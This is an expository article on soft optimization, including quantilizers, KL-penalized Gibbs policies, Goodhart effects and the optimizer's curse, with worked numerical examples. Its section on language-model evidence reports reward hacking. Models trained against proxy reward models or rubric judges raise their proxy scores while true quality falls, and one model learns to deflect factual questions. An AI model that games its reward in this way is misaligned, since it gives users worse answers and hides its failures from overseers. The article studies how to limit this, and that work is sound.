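# Decision-theoretic justifications for regularized optimization under proxy-reward uncertainty

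## Choosing actions by an imperfect measure of value

Soft optimization, also called mild or regularized optimization, is a family of methods for choosing actions that score well on some measure while stopping short of the highest score available. People use these methods when the measure only approximates what they want. A clinician may compare treatments by an outcome that a trial happened to record. A company may train a language model to score well on a reward model, which is a learned function that predicts human judgements. In both cases the score can differ from the value it is meant to measure, and a search for the highest score may select actions whose scores overstate their value. Economists, statisticians and machine-learning researchers have offered justifications for soft optimization that rest on different assumptions about how the measure goes wrong.

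### True value, proxy and base distribution

The true value of an action x, written V(x), is how much of what the decision-maker wants x would bring about. The decision-maker cannot observe V or write it down in full, but it has a proxy, U(x), a score it can compute for every action. The proxy error is U(x) − V(x), which is positive where the proxy overstates an action's value.

Carey's *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019) adapts Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car sits between two hills. True performance is the original game's score, which drops by one with every time step, but the learner's explicit reward is the car's displacement to the right. Carey writes true performance as the explicit reward plus an unknown implicit reward. The implicit reward is the proxy error with its sign reversed.

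The decision-maker commits to a policy π, a probability distribution over actions, before it knows V. An action is then drawn at random from π, and the policy's true value is the average of V(x) weighted by π(x). A policy may put all its probability on one action, but most soft rules spread it over several.

A soft optimizer also needs a base distribution π0, a reference distribution over actions from which it departs only to a limited degree. Carey takes π0 from human demonstrations. For a language model, it is usually the model before training on the proxy. Whether anyone has a base distribution worth trusting is a separate question. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, asks where trusted distributions come from but does not settle the question.

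An example with four actions, a, b, c and d, is enough to show how the rules differ. The base distribution π0 assigns them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.19 and 0.01, and their proxy scores are 0, 1, 2 and 5. Following π0 gives an expected proxy score of 0.73. Action d has by far the highest proxy score and is also the least likely under π0.

### Ranking policies when V is unknown

Decision theory describes such a problem with a set of available choices, a list of possible states of the world, and a function that gives the welfare of each choice in each state. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, sets these out for public policy, and they carry over directly. The choices are policies. The states are the true value functions that the decision-maker regards as possible given the proxy; together they form the uncertainty set. Welfare is the policy's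 average V. If one policy does at least as well as another under every possible V and strictly better under some, the second is dominated and nobody has reason to choose it. The difficulty lies in choosing among policies that nothing dominates, and three criteria for doing so are prominent:

- **Expected value.** Put a probability distribution on the uncertainty set and choose the policy with the highest true value on average over that distribution.
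- **Maximin.** Choose the policy whose worst-case true value over the set is highest: max over π of min over V of Σ π(x)V(x).
- **Minimax regret.** For each possible V, measure how far the policy falls short of the best policy for that V. Choose the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest.

The statistician Abraham Wald studied the expected-value and worst-case criteria in the 1940s, and L. J. Savage suggested minimax regret in a 1951 review of Wald's book, according to *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024).

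Maximin and minimax regret are easy to confuse because both depend on extremes. Manski separates them with a choice between two treatments whose effects are known only to lie within bounds. If, for example, treatment A yields between 0.4 and 0.6 and treatment B between 0.3 and 0.9, maximin selects A because its lower bound is higher. The most one could lose by choosing A is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, compared with 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 for B, so minimax regret selects B. If the planner may split the population, maximin still assigns everyone to A, but minimax regret assigns 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3), or 62.5 per cent, to B and the rest to A, which cuts the largest possible regret to about 0.19.

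This matters for soft optimization because soft policies usually randomize, and only some of the criteria can recommend that. Expected value never strictly favours randomizing. As *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) points out, expected utility is linear in the policy's probabilities, so some single action always does as well as any mixture. A decision-maker with a distribution over V may prefer c to d, but it does not need a lottery between them. Expected value favours a lottery only when something is added, such as a penalty for moving away from π0 or a limit on computation. Minimax regret can require randomizing without any such addition, as with the two treatments. Maximin can too, when different actions cannot all take their worst values at once. For example, if one of two actions is worth 1 and the other 0, but the decision-maker does not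 know which, tossing a coin guarantees an expected value of one half, while either action alone guarantees only 0.

All of this takes the uncertainty set as given. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, note that abstract theory gives no guidance on what to put in it. Omitting realistic states makes some actions wrongly look dominated, while including unrealistic ones keeps some bad actions that should be eliminated. Their remedy is to grade each state between 0 (impossible) and 1 and weight welfare by the grade. This weighting gives sensible results with expected value and minimax regret, but often not with maximin. If welfare is always positive, a state graded zero has the lowest weighted welfare, so a state the decision-maker considers impossible sets the worst case for every action. Classical maximin avoids this problem by including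 or excluding each state outright, but it then depends entirely on including the right states.

### The soft rules

A maximizer of the proxy plays d with certainty. The alternatives all favour high-proxy actions, and they differ in what holds them back.

A quantilizer ranks actions by the proxy and samples from the top fraction q of the probability in the base distribution π0. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a paper that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced in *New paper* (2015). If the cut falls partway through an action's probability, Carey's definition gives that action whatever probability remains. With q = 0.1 in the example, d contributes its whole 0.01 and c contributes 0.09 of its 0.19. Dividing by 0.1 gives c a probability of 0.9 and d a probability of 0.1, for an expected proxy of 2.3. Setting q = 1 returns the base distribution, and shrinking q towards zero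 returns the action with the highest proxy value among those π0 ever plays. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under π0, and Taylor used this cap to derive a bound on costs that the proxy omits.

Satisficing means accepting any option that clears a threshold. This alone restrains an agent very little. Since d clears every threshold that c does, an agent that always played d would still be satisficing. MIRI raises a version of this objection, that maximizing can be a very effective way to satisfice. The restraint depends on how the agent searches. If it draws actions from π0 and takes the first with a proxy score of at least 2, it plays c with probability 0.95 and d with probability 0.05, exactly as the quantilizer with q = 0.2 does. The two rules diverge when the proxy scores change, because the satisficer fixes a minimum score and the quantilizer fixes a share of π0.

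The KL penalty works by charging for distance. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of π from π0 is

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(x) log(π(x)/π0(x)),

the average, over actions drawn from π, of the logarithm of how much likelier π makes them than π0 did. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It is infinite if π plays something that π0 never plays. The penalized objective is the expected proxy minus β times this divergence, so a larger β means a softer choice.

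Early stopping limits the search without changing the objective. The decision-maker starts from π0, increases the proxy value step by step, and stops before the optimization is complete.

### Why the KL penalty leads to the Gibbs policy

The best policy under a KL penalty has a closed form. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives it for language models, and Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, use an identity that makes the reason plain. Let Z be the average of exp(U(x)/β) under the base distribution, and define the Gibbs policy as

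π\*(x) = π0(x) exp(U(x)/β) / Z.

Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the proxy in terms of this policy:

U(x) = β log Z + β log(π\*(x)/π0(x)).

Now put that expression for U into the penalized objective of an arbitrary policy π. The terms in π0 cancel, and what remains is

expected proxy − β KL(π‖π0) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π\*).

The term β log Z does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions coincide, so the right-hand side is largest when π equals π\*, where it equals β log Z. Every other policy falls short of this optimum by β times its KL divergence from the Gibbs policy.

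With β = 1 in the example, the four weights π0(x) exp(U(x)) are 0.5, 0.815, 1.404 and 1.484. They sum to Z = 4.20, and log Z = 1.436. Dividing each weight by Z gives the last row of the table.

| Rule | a | b | c | d | Expected proxy | KL from π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Proxy score U* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | | |
| Base distribution π0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Maximizer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 4.61 |
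| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 1.63 |
| Satisficer drawing from π0, threshold 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.15 | 1.61 |
| Gibbs policy, β = 1 | 0.119 | 0.194 | 0.334 | 0.353 | 2.63 | 1.19 |

The value can be checked from the table, where 2.63 − 1.19 = 1.44, which matches log Z up to rounding. On the same penalized scale, the base distribution scores 0.73, the quantilizer 0.67 and the maximizer 0.39. The quantilizer scores lower than plain imitation of π0, but this is not a fault because it was not derived as a solution to this problem.

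Which of the two soft policies is closer to the base distribution depends on the measure of closeness. The Gibbs policy has the smaller KL divergence and also the higher expected proxy. But it makes d about 35 times as likely as π0 does, while the quantilizer makes d ten times as likely, which is the most it can. The Gibbs policy still has the smaller KL divergence because KL divergence averages over the whole policy. Its concentration on d is offset by the nearly one third of its probability that remains on a and b, where the quantilizer puts none.

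Quantilizers and Gibbs policies also use different information from the proxy. A quantilizer uses only the proxy's ranking of actions, while a Gibbs policy also depends on the size of the scores. If d's score rises from 5 to 50, the quantilizer's probabilities do not change, but the Gibbs policy with β = 1 puts almost all the probability on d. β is therefore meaningful only relative to the units of U. If every score is multiplied by ten, β must also be multiplied by ten to keep the policy the same.

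As β goes to infinity, the Gibbs policy approaches π0 and its value approaches 0.73, the base distribution's expected proxy. As β goes to zero, the policy approaches the maximizer and its value approaches 5. Ortega and colleagues give these limits in terms of an inverse temperature, 1/β. The policy can change sharply between the limits. In the example, the probability of d rises from 0.07 at β = 2 to 0.94 at β = 0.5.

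The other soft rules are related to this family. Ortega and colleagues describe a random search that draws actions from π0 and accepts each with probability exp((U(x) − U_max)/β), where U_max is the highest proxy score. This resembles satisficing, except that the chance of acceptance rises gradually with the proxy score instead of jumping from 0 to 1 at a threshold. The accepted action follows the Gibbs policy exactly. With β = 1, the search accepts d whenever it is drawn, c one time in twenty, and a less than one time in a hundred, and it needs about 35 draws on average.

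Early stopping can produce the same policies as a KL penalty. Suppose training starts at π0 and each step multiplies the probability of every action x by exp(0.1·U(x)), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. After t steps, the policy is the Gibbs policy with β = 10/t. Stopping at step ten gives the last row of the table, and stopping at step twenty gives d its probability of 0.94. The match is exact for this update, but other training procedures follow different paths away from π0, and stopping them early may not be equivalent to a KL penalty of any size.

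### What the definitions leave open

None of this shows that a soft rule is a good idea, because the Gibbs policy is optimal for the penalized proxy, while the decision-maker wants V. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) derives the penalty from an imagined opponent who alters the reward. One can therefore read the penalty as a hedge, but the case for it then depends on whether real proxy errors resemble the alterations this opponent may make.

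Neither of two simple assumptions about the proxy's error justifies a soft policy in this example. Suppose first that the proxy is never off by more than 1 for any action. Then d is worth at least 4 and c at most 3, so d dominates every other action and maximizing the proxy is right under all three criteria. Suppose instead that the proxy is exact for a, b and c, while d may be worth anything from 5 down to an unlimited loss. Because the unlimited error is confined to one known action, maximin and minimax regret both exclude d and choose c with certainty. Neither criterion justifies the quantilizer's one-in-ten chance of playing d or the Gibbs policy's one-in-three chance.

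Justifying a policy that plays c most of the time and d some of the time requires assuming something more specific about the error U − V than that the proxy is imperfect. The assumption might concern how large the errors can be, how they vary with the proxy score, or how they relate to the probabilities in π0.

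## When maximizing a proxy lowers true value

Every argument for soft optimization presupposes that pushing the proxy to its maximum can do harm. Sometimes it cannot. Write V(π) and U(π) for a policy's average true value and average proxy score, and suppose that the two differ by at most ε for every available policy. Let π_U be the policy with the highest proxy score and π_V the policy with the highest true value. Then

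V(π_U) ≥ U(π_U) − ε ≥ U(π_V) − ε ≥ V(π_V) − 2ε.

The outer steps use the bound on the error, and the middle step holds because no policy has a higher proxy score than π_U. Maximizing the proxy therefore loses at most 2ε in true value, so no soft policy can beat π_U by more than that.

Even a large proxy error is harmless if it is the same for every option, because the proxy then ranks all options correctly (*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, 2026). The loss from maximizing the proxy is at most the proxy's error on π_U, the policy it selects, minus its error on π_V, the best policy. The loss can therefore be large only if the proxy overstates the value of π_U by much more than it overstates the value of π_V.

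The 2ε bound applies to whole policies, and a small error in a single step's reward may not be small for a policy. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can stay at an intermediate goal or move on to a final goal with a large reward M. Moving on requires the agent to spend a very long time in an ordinary state, so its average reward is low. If the proxy gives the intermediate goal a reward of only a twentieth of M, the proxy-maximizing policy stays there forever.

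### Omitted features and limited resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, trace large errors to what a proxy leaves out. In their model, a state of the world is a list of features, each with a lower bound. True value and a cost function both rise with every feature, and a state is feasible only if its cost stays within a fixed limit. The proxy depends on only some of the features and rises with each one. An optimizer starts from the current state and moves through feasible states until the proxy approaches its highest feasible value.

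Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a state, every feature the proxy omits is at its lower bound in that state. If one were above its bound, lowering it slightly would leave the proxy unchanged and free resources that the optimizer could spend on a feature the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the process would not have settled.

Maximizing a proxy need not lower true value. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives a case with two features, x and y, where x + y may not exceed 5, true value is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Every unit of resources moved from x to y raises true value, so the same allocation maximizes both the proxy and true value.

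Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem adds a condition, compactness, under which optimization does harm. For any level of true value, the set of feasible states at or above that level must be closed and bounded. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction makes the world either infeasible or bad. The condition holds if and only if, for every such proxy and every level of true value, optimization eventually pushes true value to that level or below, provided that the lower bound of an omitted feature is low enough. Compactness typically results from diminishing returns. In the paper's example, a recommender system trades off advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Optimizing any two of the four raises total value at first and eventually lowers it.

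Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong, using an example in which x is happiness and y is beauty. True value is x + y, the proxy is x, and the constraints are x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 and 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. True value is highest, at about 6.64, when x and y are both about 3.32. Maximizing the proxy gives x of about 4.25 and y of 0, for a true value of about 4.25.

Suppose optimization starts at (3, 3), where true value is 6. If the optimizer uses up the spare resources first, x rises to 3.58 and true value to 6.58. After that, x can grow only if y shrinks, and true value falls to 4.25. From a start at (2, 2), where true value is 4, the same optimization ends in a small improvement. Compactness holds in both cases, so it does not guarantee harm. True value improves in the second case because y has a lower bound. If y could fall to −10, x would gain only another 0.07 and true value would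 end near −5.7.

The condition is too strong because it excludes every measure of true value that has a minimum. Replacing x + y with 1/(1 + exp(−(x + y))) preserves the ranking of states, and optimizing x still does the same kind of damage. But every feasible state now has a true value above 0, and these states form an unbounded set because the definition of compactness ignores the features' lower bounds.

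Neth proposes two replacements:

- **Minimal Balance.** In every feasible state that maximizes true value, some omitted feature is above its lower bound. It follows that maximizing the proxy does not maximize true value.
- **Actual Balance.** Some omitted feature is above its lower bound now, and every feasible state with that feature at its lower bound is worse than the current state. It follows that maximizing the proxy eventually makes things worse than they are now.

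In the happiness example, Minimal Balance holds from both starting points, (2, 2) and (3, 3), while Actual Balance holds only from (3, 3). Checking Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states by true value, and checking Minimal Balance requires only knowing which states are best, so neither requires true value to be measurable on a scale.

However, assuming Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion. Anyone who accepts it already believes that the end point is worse than the present, and the first theorem adds only that optimization leads there. The theorem also requires every omitted feature to use up resources that the proxy's features could use. An omitted feature that uses no resources, or that helps produce what the proxy measures, need not fall. Finally, the theorem concerns only the end of the process, so it doesn't show how soon the harm begins.

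Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest holding the omitted features constant, or repeatedly switching to a proxy for whichever features currently matter most. Neth objects that both remedies require measuring things that people adopted a proxy to avoid measuring. Neth's suggestion, "chill optimization", is to optimize the best available proxy, stop when true value starts to fall, build a better proxy and repeat. This is early stopping guided by feedback, with no base distribution. It only requires knowing whether true value is rising or falling, but Neth concedes that this can be hard to tell when effects are delayed or have other causes. If the optimizer is an AI system, the method also assumes that it will let people switch it off.

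### Strong, weak and benign Goodhart effects

A second line of work drops features and costs and treats the proxy's error as random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, draw options from a distribution, keep the top fraction α by proxy score, and study how true value changes as α shrinks. A quantilizer with q = α makes the same selection, so their theorems also describe a quantilizer's performance as q approaches zero. The results depend on the error's distribution. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, extend the analysis to errors that depend on true value.

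| True value | Proxy error | Expected true value as selection tightens |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal, independent | Keeps rising |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential, independent | Rises, then stays constant |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law, independent | Rises, then falls back to the average of 0.5 |
| Exponential | Power law, larger when true value is low | Eventually falls towards its minimum of 0 |
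| No upper limit on how bad it can be | Power law, heaviest tail when true value is lowest | Eventually falls without limit |

In the first row, which Majka and El-Mhamdi call benign, the correlation between proxy and true value vanishes among the selected options, but true value still goes to its maximum. In their weak effect, expected true value stays below some level short of its maximum, and in their strong effect it goes to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's earlier paper uses "strong" more loosely, for any case in which further optimization does harm. The third row is therefore strong by that definition but only weak by Majka and El-Mhamdi's.

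By Majka and El-Mhamdi's formula, when true value V and the error are jointly normal, expected true value among the selected options grows in proportion to the proxy threshold, with a coefficient equal to the covariance of the proxy U and V divided by the variance of U. Any proxy that correlates positively with true value at the outset therefore remains worth maximizing. Expected true value can rise and then fall only if V and the error are not jointly normal.

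The initial correlation between the proxy and true value is, by itself, a poor guide to how hard one can optimize. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that with power-law errors, selecting a top fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) can backfire, where ρ is the correlation before selection. For a correlation of 0.99, this limit is the top 14 per cent. Selecting the top 1 per cent without passing the limit requires a correlation of 0.99995. With normal errors, they approximate that a correlation of 0.99 keeps the proxy informative down to roughly the top one in 50 billion.

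*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) concludes that the strong effect is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because the error can grow in any of the many respects the proxy leaves unconstrained. It argues that developers should limit optimization on principle, because nobody can write V down and so nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. Ignorance of the error's distribution supports caution, but it does not show that the harmful cases are the usual ones or where to set the limit.

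### Evidence from language models

Experimenters can look directly for the point where optimizing the proxy starts to lower V by using a stronger model in place of V. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as this "gold" standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of these to train smaller reward models as proxies. They then optimized a language model against a proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from π0 and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

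In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from π0, and a and b as fitted constants, the curves were

- best-of-n: d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d).

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the curve's formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given divergence, but made training settle earlier, much as early stopping would. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to their training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without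 a separate reward model.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) finds the same fall in models trained on a newer kind of proxy, the rubric. A rubric is a list of criteria that a cheap judge model checks one by one. A stronger judge then graded the results. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72 per cent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak, to about 46 per cent. A constant bias in a judge would shift its whole curve up or down, so it could not produce this divergence. Randomly leaving out about half of the criteria at each step, which changes the proxy but not the strength of optimization, reduced the fall on science questions to 16.4 points.

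In other experiments the gold score levels off instead. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small models with a KL penalty of β = 0.005. By the end, 41 to 66 per cent of the gain in proxy score was not matched by a gain in the gold score, but the gold score had dropped by at most 0.1 standard deviations from its peak. Wang and colleagues credit the KL penalty for keeping the drop small. The evidence for this is thin. The drop was 0.067 with β = 0.001 and at most 0.007 with β = 0.01 or 0.05, but they ran each of these settings only once, and the drop varied between 0 and 0.1 across the main runs.

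An average that stays level can also hide a collapse in something the proxy does not measure. Neither proxy in that study measured factual accuracy. In one pairing of model and proxy, the share of factual questions answered correctly fell from 35 to 2 per cent because the model learned to deflect questions, typically by explaining how to look up the answer. Factual accuracy here resembles the omitted features in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, although the experiment does not show that competition for resources caused the decline.

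The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes it as inevitable that true value rises and then falls under a broad class of best-of-n methods. That cannot hold for every proxy, since a proxy whose error is constant never causes a fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which true value can improve steadily, rise and then fall, decline from the start, or decline and then improve.

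How far to optimize also depends on how much data went into the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model true rewards as independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they prove that the gain over π0 is at most

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm arises because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and the best of n normal draws exceeds the mean by about σ√(2 log n). The bound suggests letting K grow in step with log(pM), since a larger K adds risk without raising the attainable gain.

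They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak gold score, and log M accounted for 99.0 per cent. Returns diminish quickly in either case, because 500 times as much data raises the square root of log M by only 40 per cent. The result shows how fast to relax the limit on K as M grows, but not where to set it, because p is unknown in practice.

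To show that gains of this order are achievable, Aouad and colleagues use the expected true reward given the comparison data as their proxy. A policy's average score on this proxy equals its average true value, so relaxing the limit on K may not raise true value on average but cannot lower it. This is not guaranteed for ordinary trained reward models.

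## The optimizer's curse and Bayesian correction

Aouad and colleagues use the expected true reward given the data as their proxy, a remedy that decision analysts had already proposed for a more general problem. When an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate, that option is on average worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased (its errors average out to zero). *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and proposed Bayesian methods to correct for it.

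### Why the selected option disappoints

In their simplest example, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, three options are all truly worth zero. Each proxy score is the true value plus independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each score averages zero, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so a decision-maker who takes the highest score at face value is disappointed by 0.85 on average. The expected disappointment rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten, because a large positive error is more likely to occur when there are more options.

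The general proof is short. Let w be the option with the highest proxy score and m the option with the highest true value. Then

U(w) − V(w) ≥ U(w) − V(m) ≥ U(m) − V(m).

The first step holds because m is worth at least as much as w, and the second because w has the highest score. The last expression averages zero because the true values alone determine which option is m, and m's score is unbiased. Expected disappointment is therefore never negative. According to *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), it is zero only if the best option is certain to get the highest score.

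The effect weakens as the true values move apart, because noise then has less influence on which option is chosen. With true values of −1, 0 and 1, expected disappointment is 0.54, and the best option is chosen 73 per cent of the time. Smith and Winkler's original figures for this effect were too low (0.22 for the expected disappointment here), and they corrected them in 2007.

Errors that all options share do not cause the optimizer's curse. In another example that Ben-Haim reproduces, two options have equal true values, and each score is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one score is too high three-quarters of the time, so the chosen option is usually overrated. If the errors always coincide, the chosen option is overrated half the time and underrated the other half, so the average disappointment is zero.

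Picking the option with the highest score can be a good decision even if the result is disappointing. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, stresses that the fault lies in the forecast, not the choice. Suppose three options have true values of −1, 0 and 1. Picking one at random gives an expected disappointment of zero, but also an average true value of zero. Picking the highest score selects the best option with probability 0.73, so even if every mistake lands on the worst option, the average true value is 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46.

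### Shrinking the scores

Smith and Winkler treat each score as evidence about the true value and combine it with a prior, a probability distribution for what the decision-maker expected before seeing the score. In the simplest version, the prior for V is normal with mean m and variance τ², and the noise is normal with mean zero and variance σ². By Bayes' rule, the probability density of V given the score U is proportional to

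exp(−(V − m)²/2τ²) × exp(−(U − V)²/2σ²).

The combined exponent is quadratic in V, so the result is another normal distribution, whose mean lies where the density peaks. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives (U − V)/σ² = (V − m)/τ². The solution is the corrected score

W = m + α(U − m), where α = 1/(1 + σ²/τ²).

The shrinkage factor α is the fraction of the score's distance from the prior mean that remains after the correction. It equals the covariance of U and V divided by the variance of U, which is also the coefficient in Majka and El-Mhamdi's formula for jointly normal values and errors.

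If the prior and the noise model are right, choosing by W removes the expected disappointment. The scores determine the corrected scores, and therefore which option k the decision-maker selects. By definition, W(k) is the average true value of k given those scores, so the average gap between W(k) and V(k) is zero for every possible set of scores, and hence zero overall. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* adds that choosing by W gives at least as much true value on average as choosing by U, because W(k) is at least as high as the corrected score of whichever option has the highest U.

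The proof of zero disappointment does not depend on k having the highest corrected score. Any rule that selects based on the scores, including a quantilizer or a coin toss, has zero expected disappointment when W is the forecast. Avoiding disappointment is therefore no reason to prefer a soft rule to a hard one.

### When the correction changes the choice

If all options have the same prior and the same noise level, the correction usually lowers the top score but doesn't change the ranking. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a charity evaluator comparing 30 programmes. The number of lives saved per programme had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100, and the evaluator's errors had a standard deviation of 50. The evaluator typically overestimated the top programme by about 50 lives. Here α is 0.8, so an estimate of 250 lives shrinks to 200. After this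 correction, overestimates and underestimates were equally common, but the evaluator picked the same programme.

The curse is also not a reason to search less. If true values and noise both have variance 1, α is one half. Going from three options to ten then raises the expected disappointment from 0.60 to 1.09, but it raises the average true value of the chosen option by the same amount.

When options have unequal noise, the correction can reverse their ranking. Let the prior have mean 0 and variance 1. An option with a score of 3 and a noise standard deviation of 2 has α = 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, so its corrected score is 0.6. An option with a score of 1.5 and a noise standard deviation of 0.5 has α = 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, so its corrected score is 1.2 and it is the better choice.

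titotal tested this case by making the errors four times as large for half of the 30 programmes, without changing how good those programmes really were. The highest raw estimate belonged to one of these speculative programmes 93 per cent of the time. Ignoring the speculative programmes altogether saved nearly twice as many lives as following the raw estimates. Choosing by corrected estimates did better still, and selected a well-measured programme about 90 per cent of the time.

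### Why expected value never requires a lottery

Once every action x has a corrected score W(x), the expected true value of a policy π is Σ π(x)W(x). This is a weighted average of the corrected scores, so no randomized policy can beat always playing an action with the largest W. A randomized policy ties only if every action it plays has that largest score.

Consider again the actions a, b, c and d, with proxy scores of 0, 1, 2 and 5. Suppose the scores of a, b and c are exact, while d is worth −10 with probability p and 5 otherwise. The expected value of d is then 5 − 15p, which exceeds c's value of 2 only when p is below 0.2. The table gives each policy's expected true value.

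| Policy | p = 0.1 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always c | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Always d | 3.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 2.15 | 2 | 1.85 |
| Gibbs policy, β = 1 | 2.10 | 1.57 | 1.04 |

Neither soft policy ever beats the better of c and d. Uncertainty about p does not help them, because a decision-maker who thinks p is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3 uses the average, 0.2. The argument assumes that an action's value does not depend on how likely the policy is to choose it, which can fail when an opponent reacts to the policy.

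Bayesian correction can still produce choices that look cautious. Suppose that each proxy score is an average of past outcomes, and that past choices followed the base distribution π0. Among 100 observations, a, b, c and d appear 50, 30, 19 and 1 times. If the prior mean is 0 and the noise variance of a single outcome is five times the prior variance, the shrinkage factor for an action with n observations is n/(n + 5). The correction then changes the proxy scores from 0, 1, 2 and 5 to 0, 0.86, 1.58 and 0.83. The decision-maker plays c, because d's high score rests on one observation. With 1,000 observations in the same proportions and the same averages, d's corrected score would be 3.33 and c's 1.95, so the decision-maker would play d.

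In this case the correction favours actions that are common under π0, as a soft rule would, though less strongly as data accumulate. Staying near π0 could therefore serve as a rough substitute for a correction that nobody has worked out. But the corrected choice is still a single action, and it does not depend on the uncertainty that remains after the correction. Expected value does not justify the further penalty that some reward models subtract for their own uncertainty.

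### The guarantee depends on the prior

In the example with 100 observations, raising the prior mean from 0 to 2 reverses the choice. The score of c equals the new prior mean, so the correction leaves it at 2. The corrected score of d becomes 2 + 3/6 = 2.5, so the decision-maker plays d based on the same single observation.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* points out that the guarantee of zero disappointment holds only if the decision-maker's prior matches the distribution of true values. People who know little tend to adopt priors that are too wide, and so correct too little. Suppose that true values and noise both have variance 1, but the decision-maker assumes a prior variance of 4. With ten options, the highest score averages 2.18. The decision-maker multiplies it by 0.8 and expects 1.74, but the right factor is 0.5 and the option is worth 1.09 on average. This mistake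 affects only the forecast if every option's score is equally noisy, but can also lead to the wrong choice if some scores are noisier than others.

One response is to learn the prior from the scores. Smith and Winkler's hierarchical version shrinks each score towards a weighted average of an overall prior mean and the mean of the observed scores. Learning how strongly to shrink is harder because, as titotal notes, the spread of the scores mixes real differences with noise. If the scores have a variance of 2, true values might account for 1.6 and noise for 0.4, which makes α 0.8. The reverse split fits the same variance equally well but makes α 0.2. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) describes Bayesian analysis as arguably especially sensitive to the prior when selection is involved, and proposes a separate shrinkage factor for each experiment to reduce this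 sensitivity.

Another response avoids priors by using two independent sets of scores, one to choose the option and the other to forecast its value. The second set was not used in the selection, so its errors still average zero for the selected option. This removes the bias from the forecast but does not improve the choice, which is now based on only part of the data.

It also fails when the errors are systematic. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated the assignment of refugees to cities, using data built so that no assignment could beat a random one. The standard method fits a predictive model, optimizes the assignment, and uses predictions to estimate the gain in employment. In this simulation, the estimated gain was about 60 per cent. Bastani and colleagues also prove that splitting the data does not prevent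 such errors, even when the model is accurate on past data and past assignments were random.

One cause they identify is regularization, which pulls estimates towards zero where data are scarce. Bayesian shrinkage towards a prior mean of zero has the same effect, making a harmful but rarely observed action look nearly neutral. A safer check uses only past cases where the actual decision matched the new policy's, and weights each case by the inverse of that decision's probability, so unlikely decisions count for more. This works only if past decisions were partly random, and its results can be very noisy.

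### Can deep uncertainty be a probability distribution?

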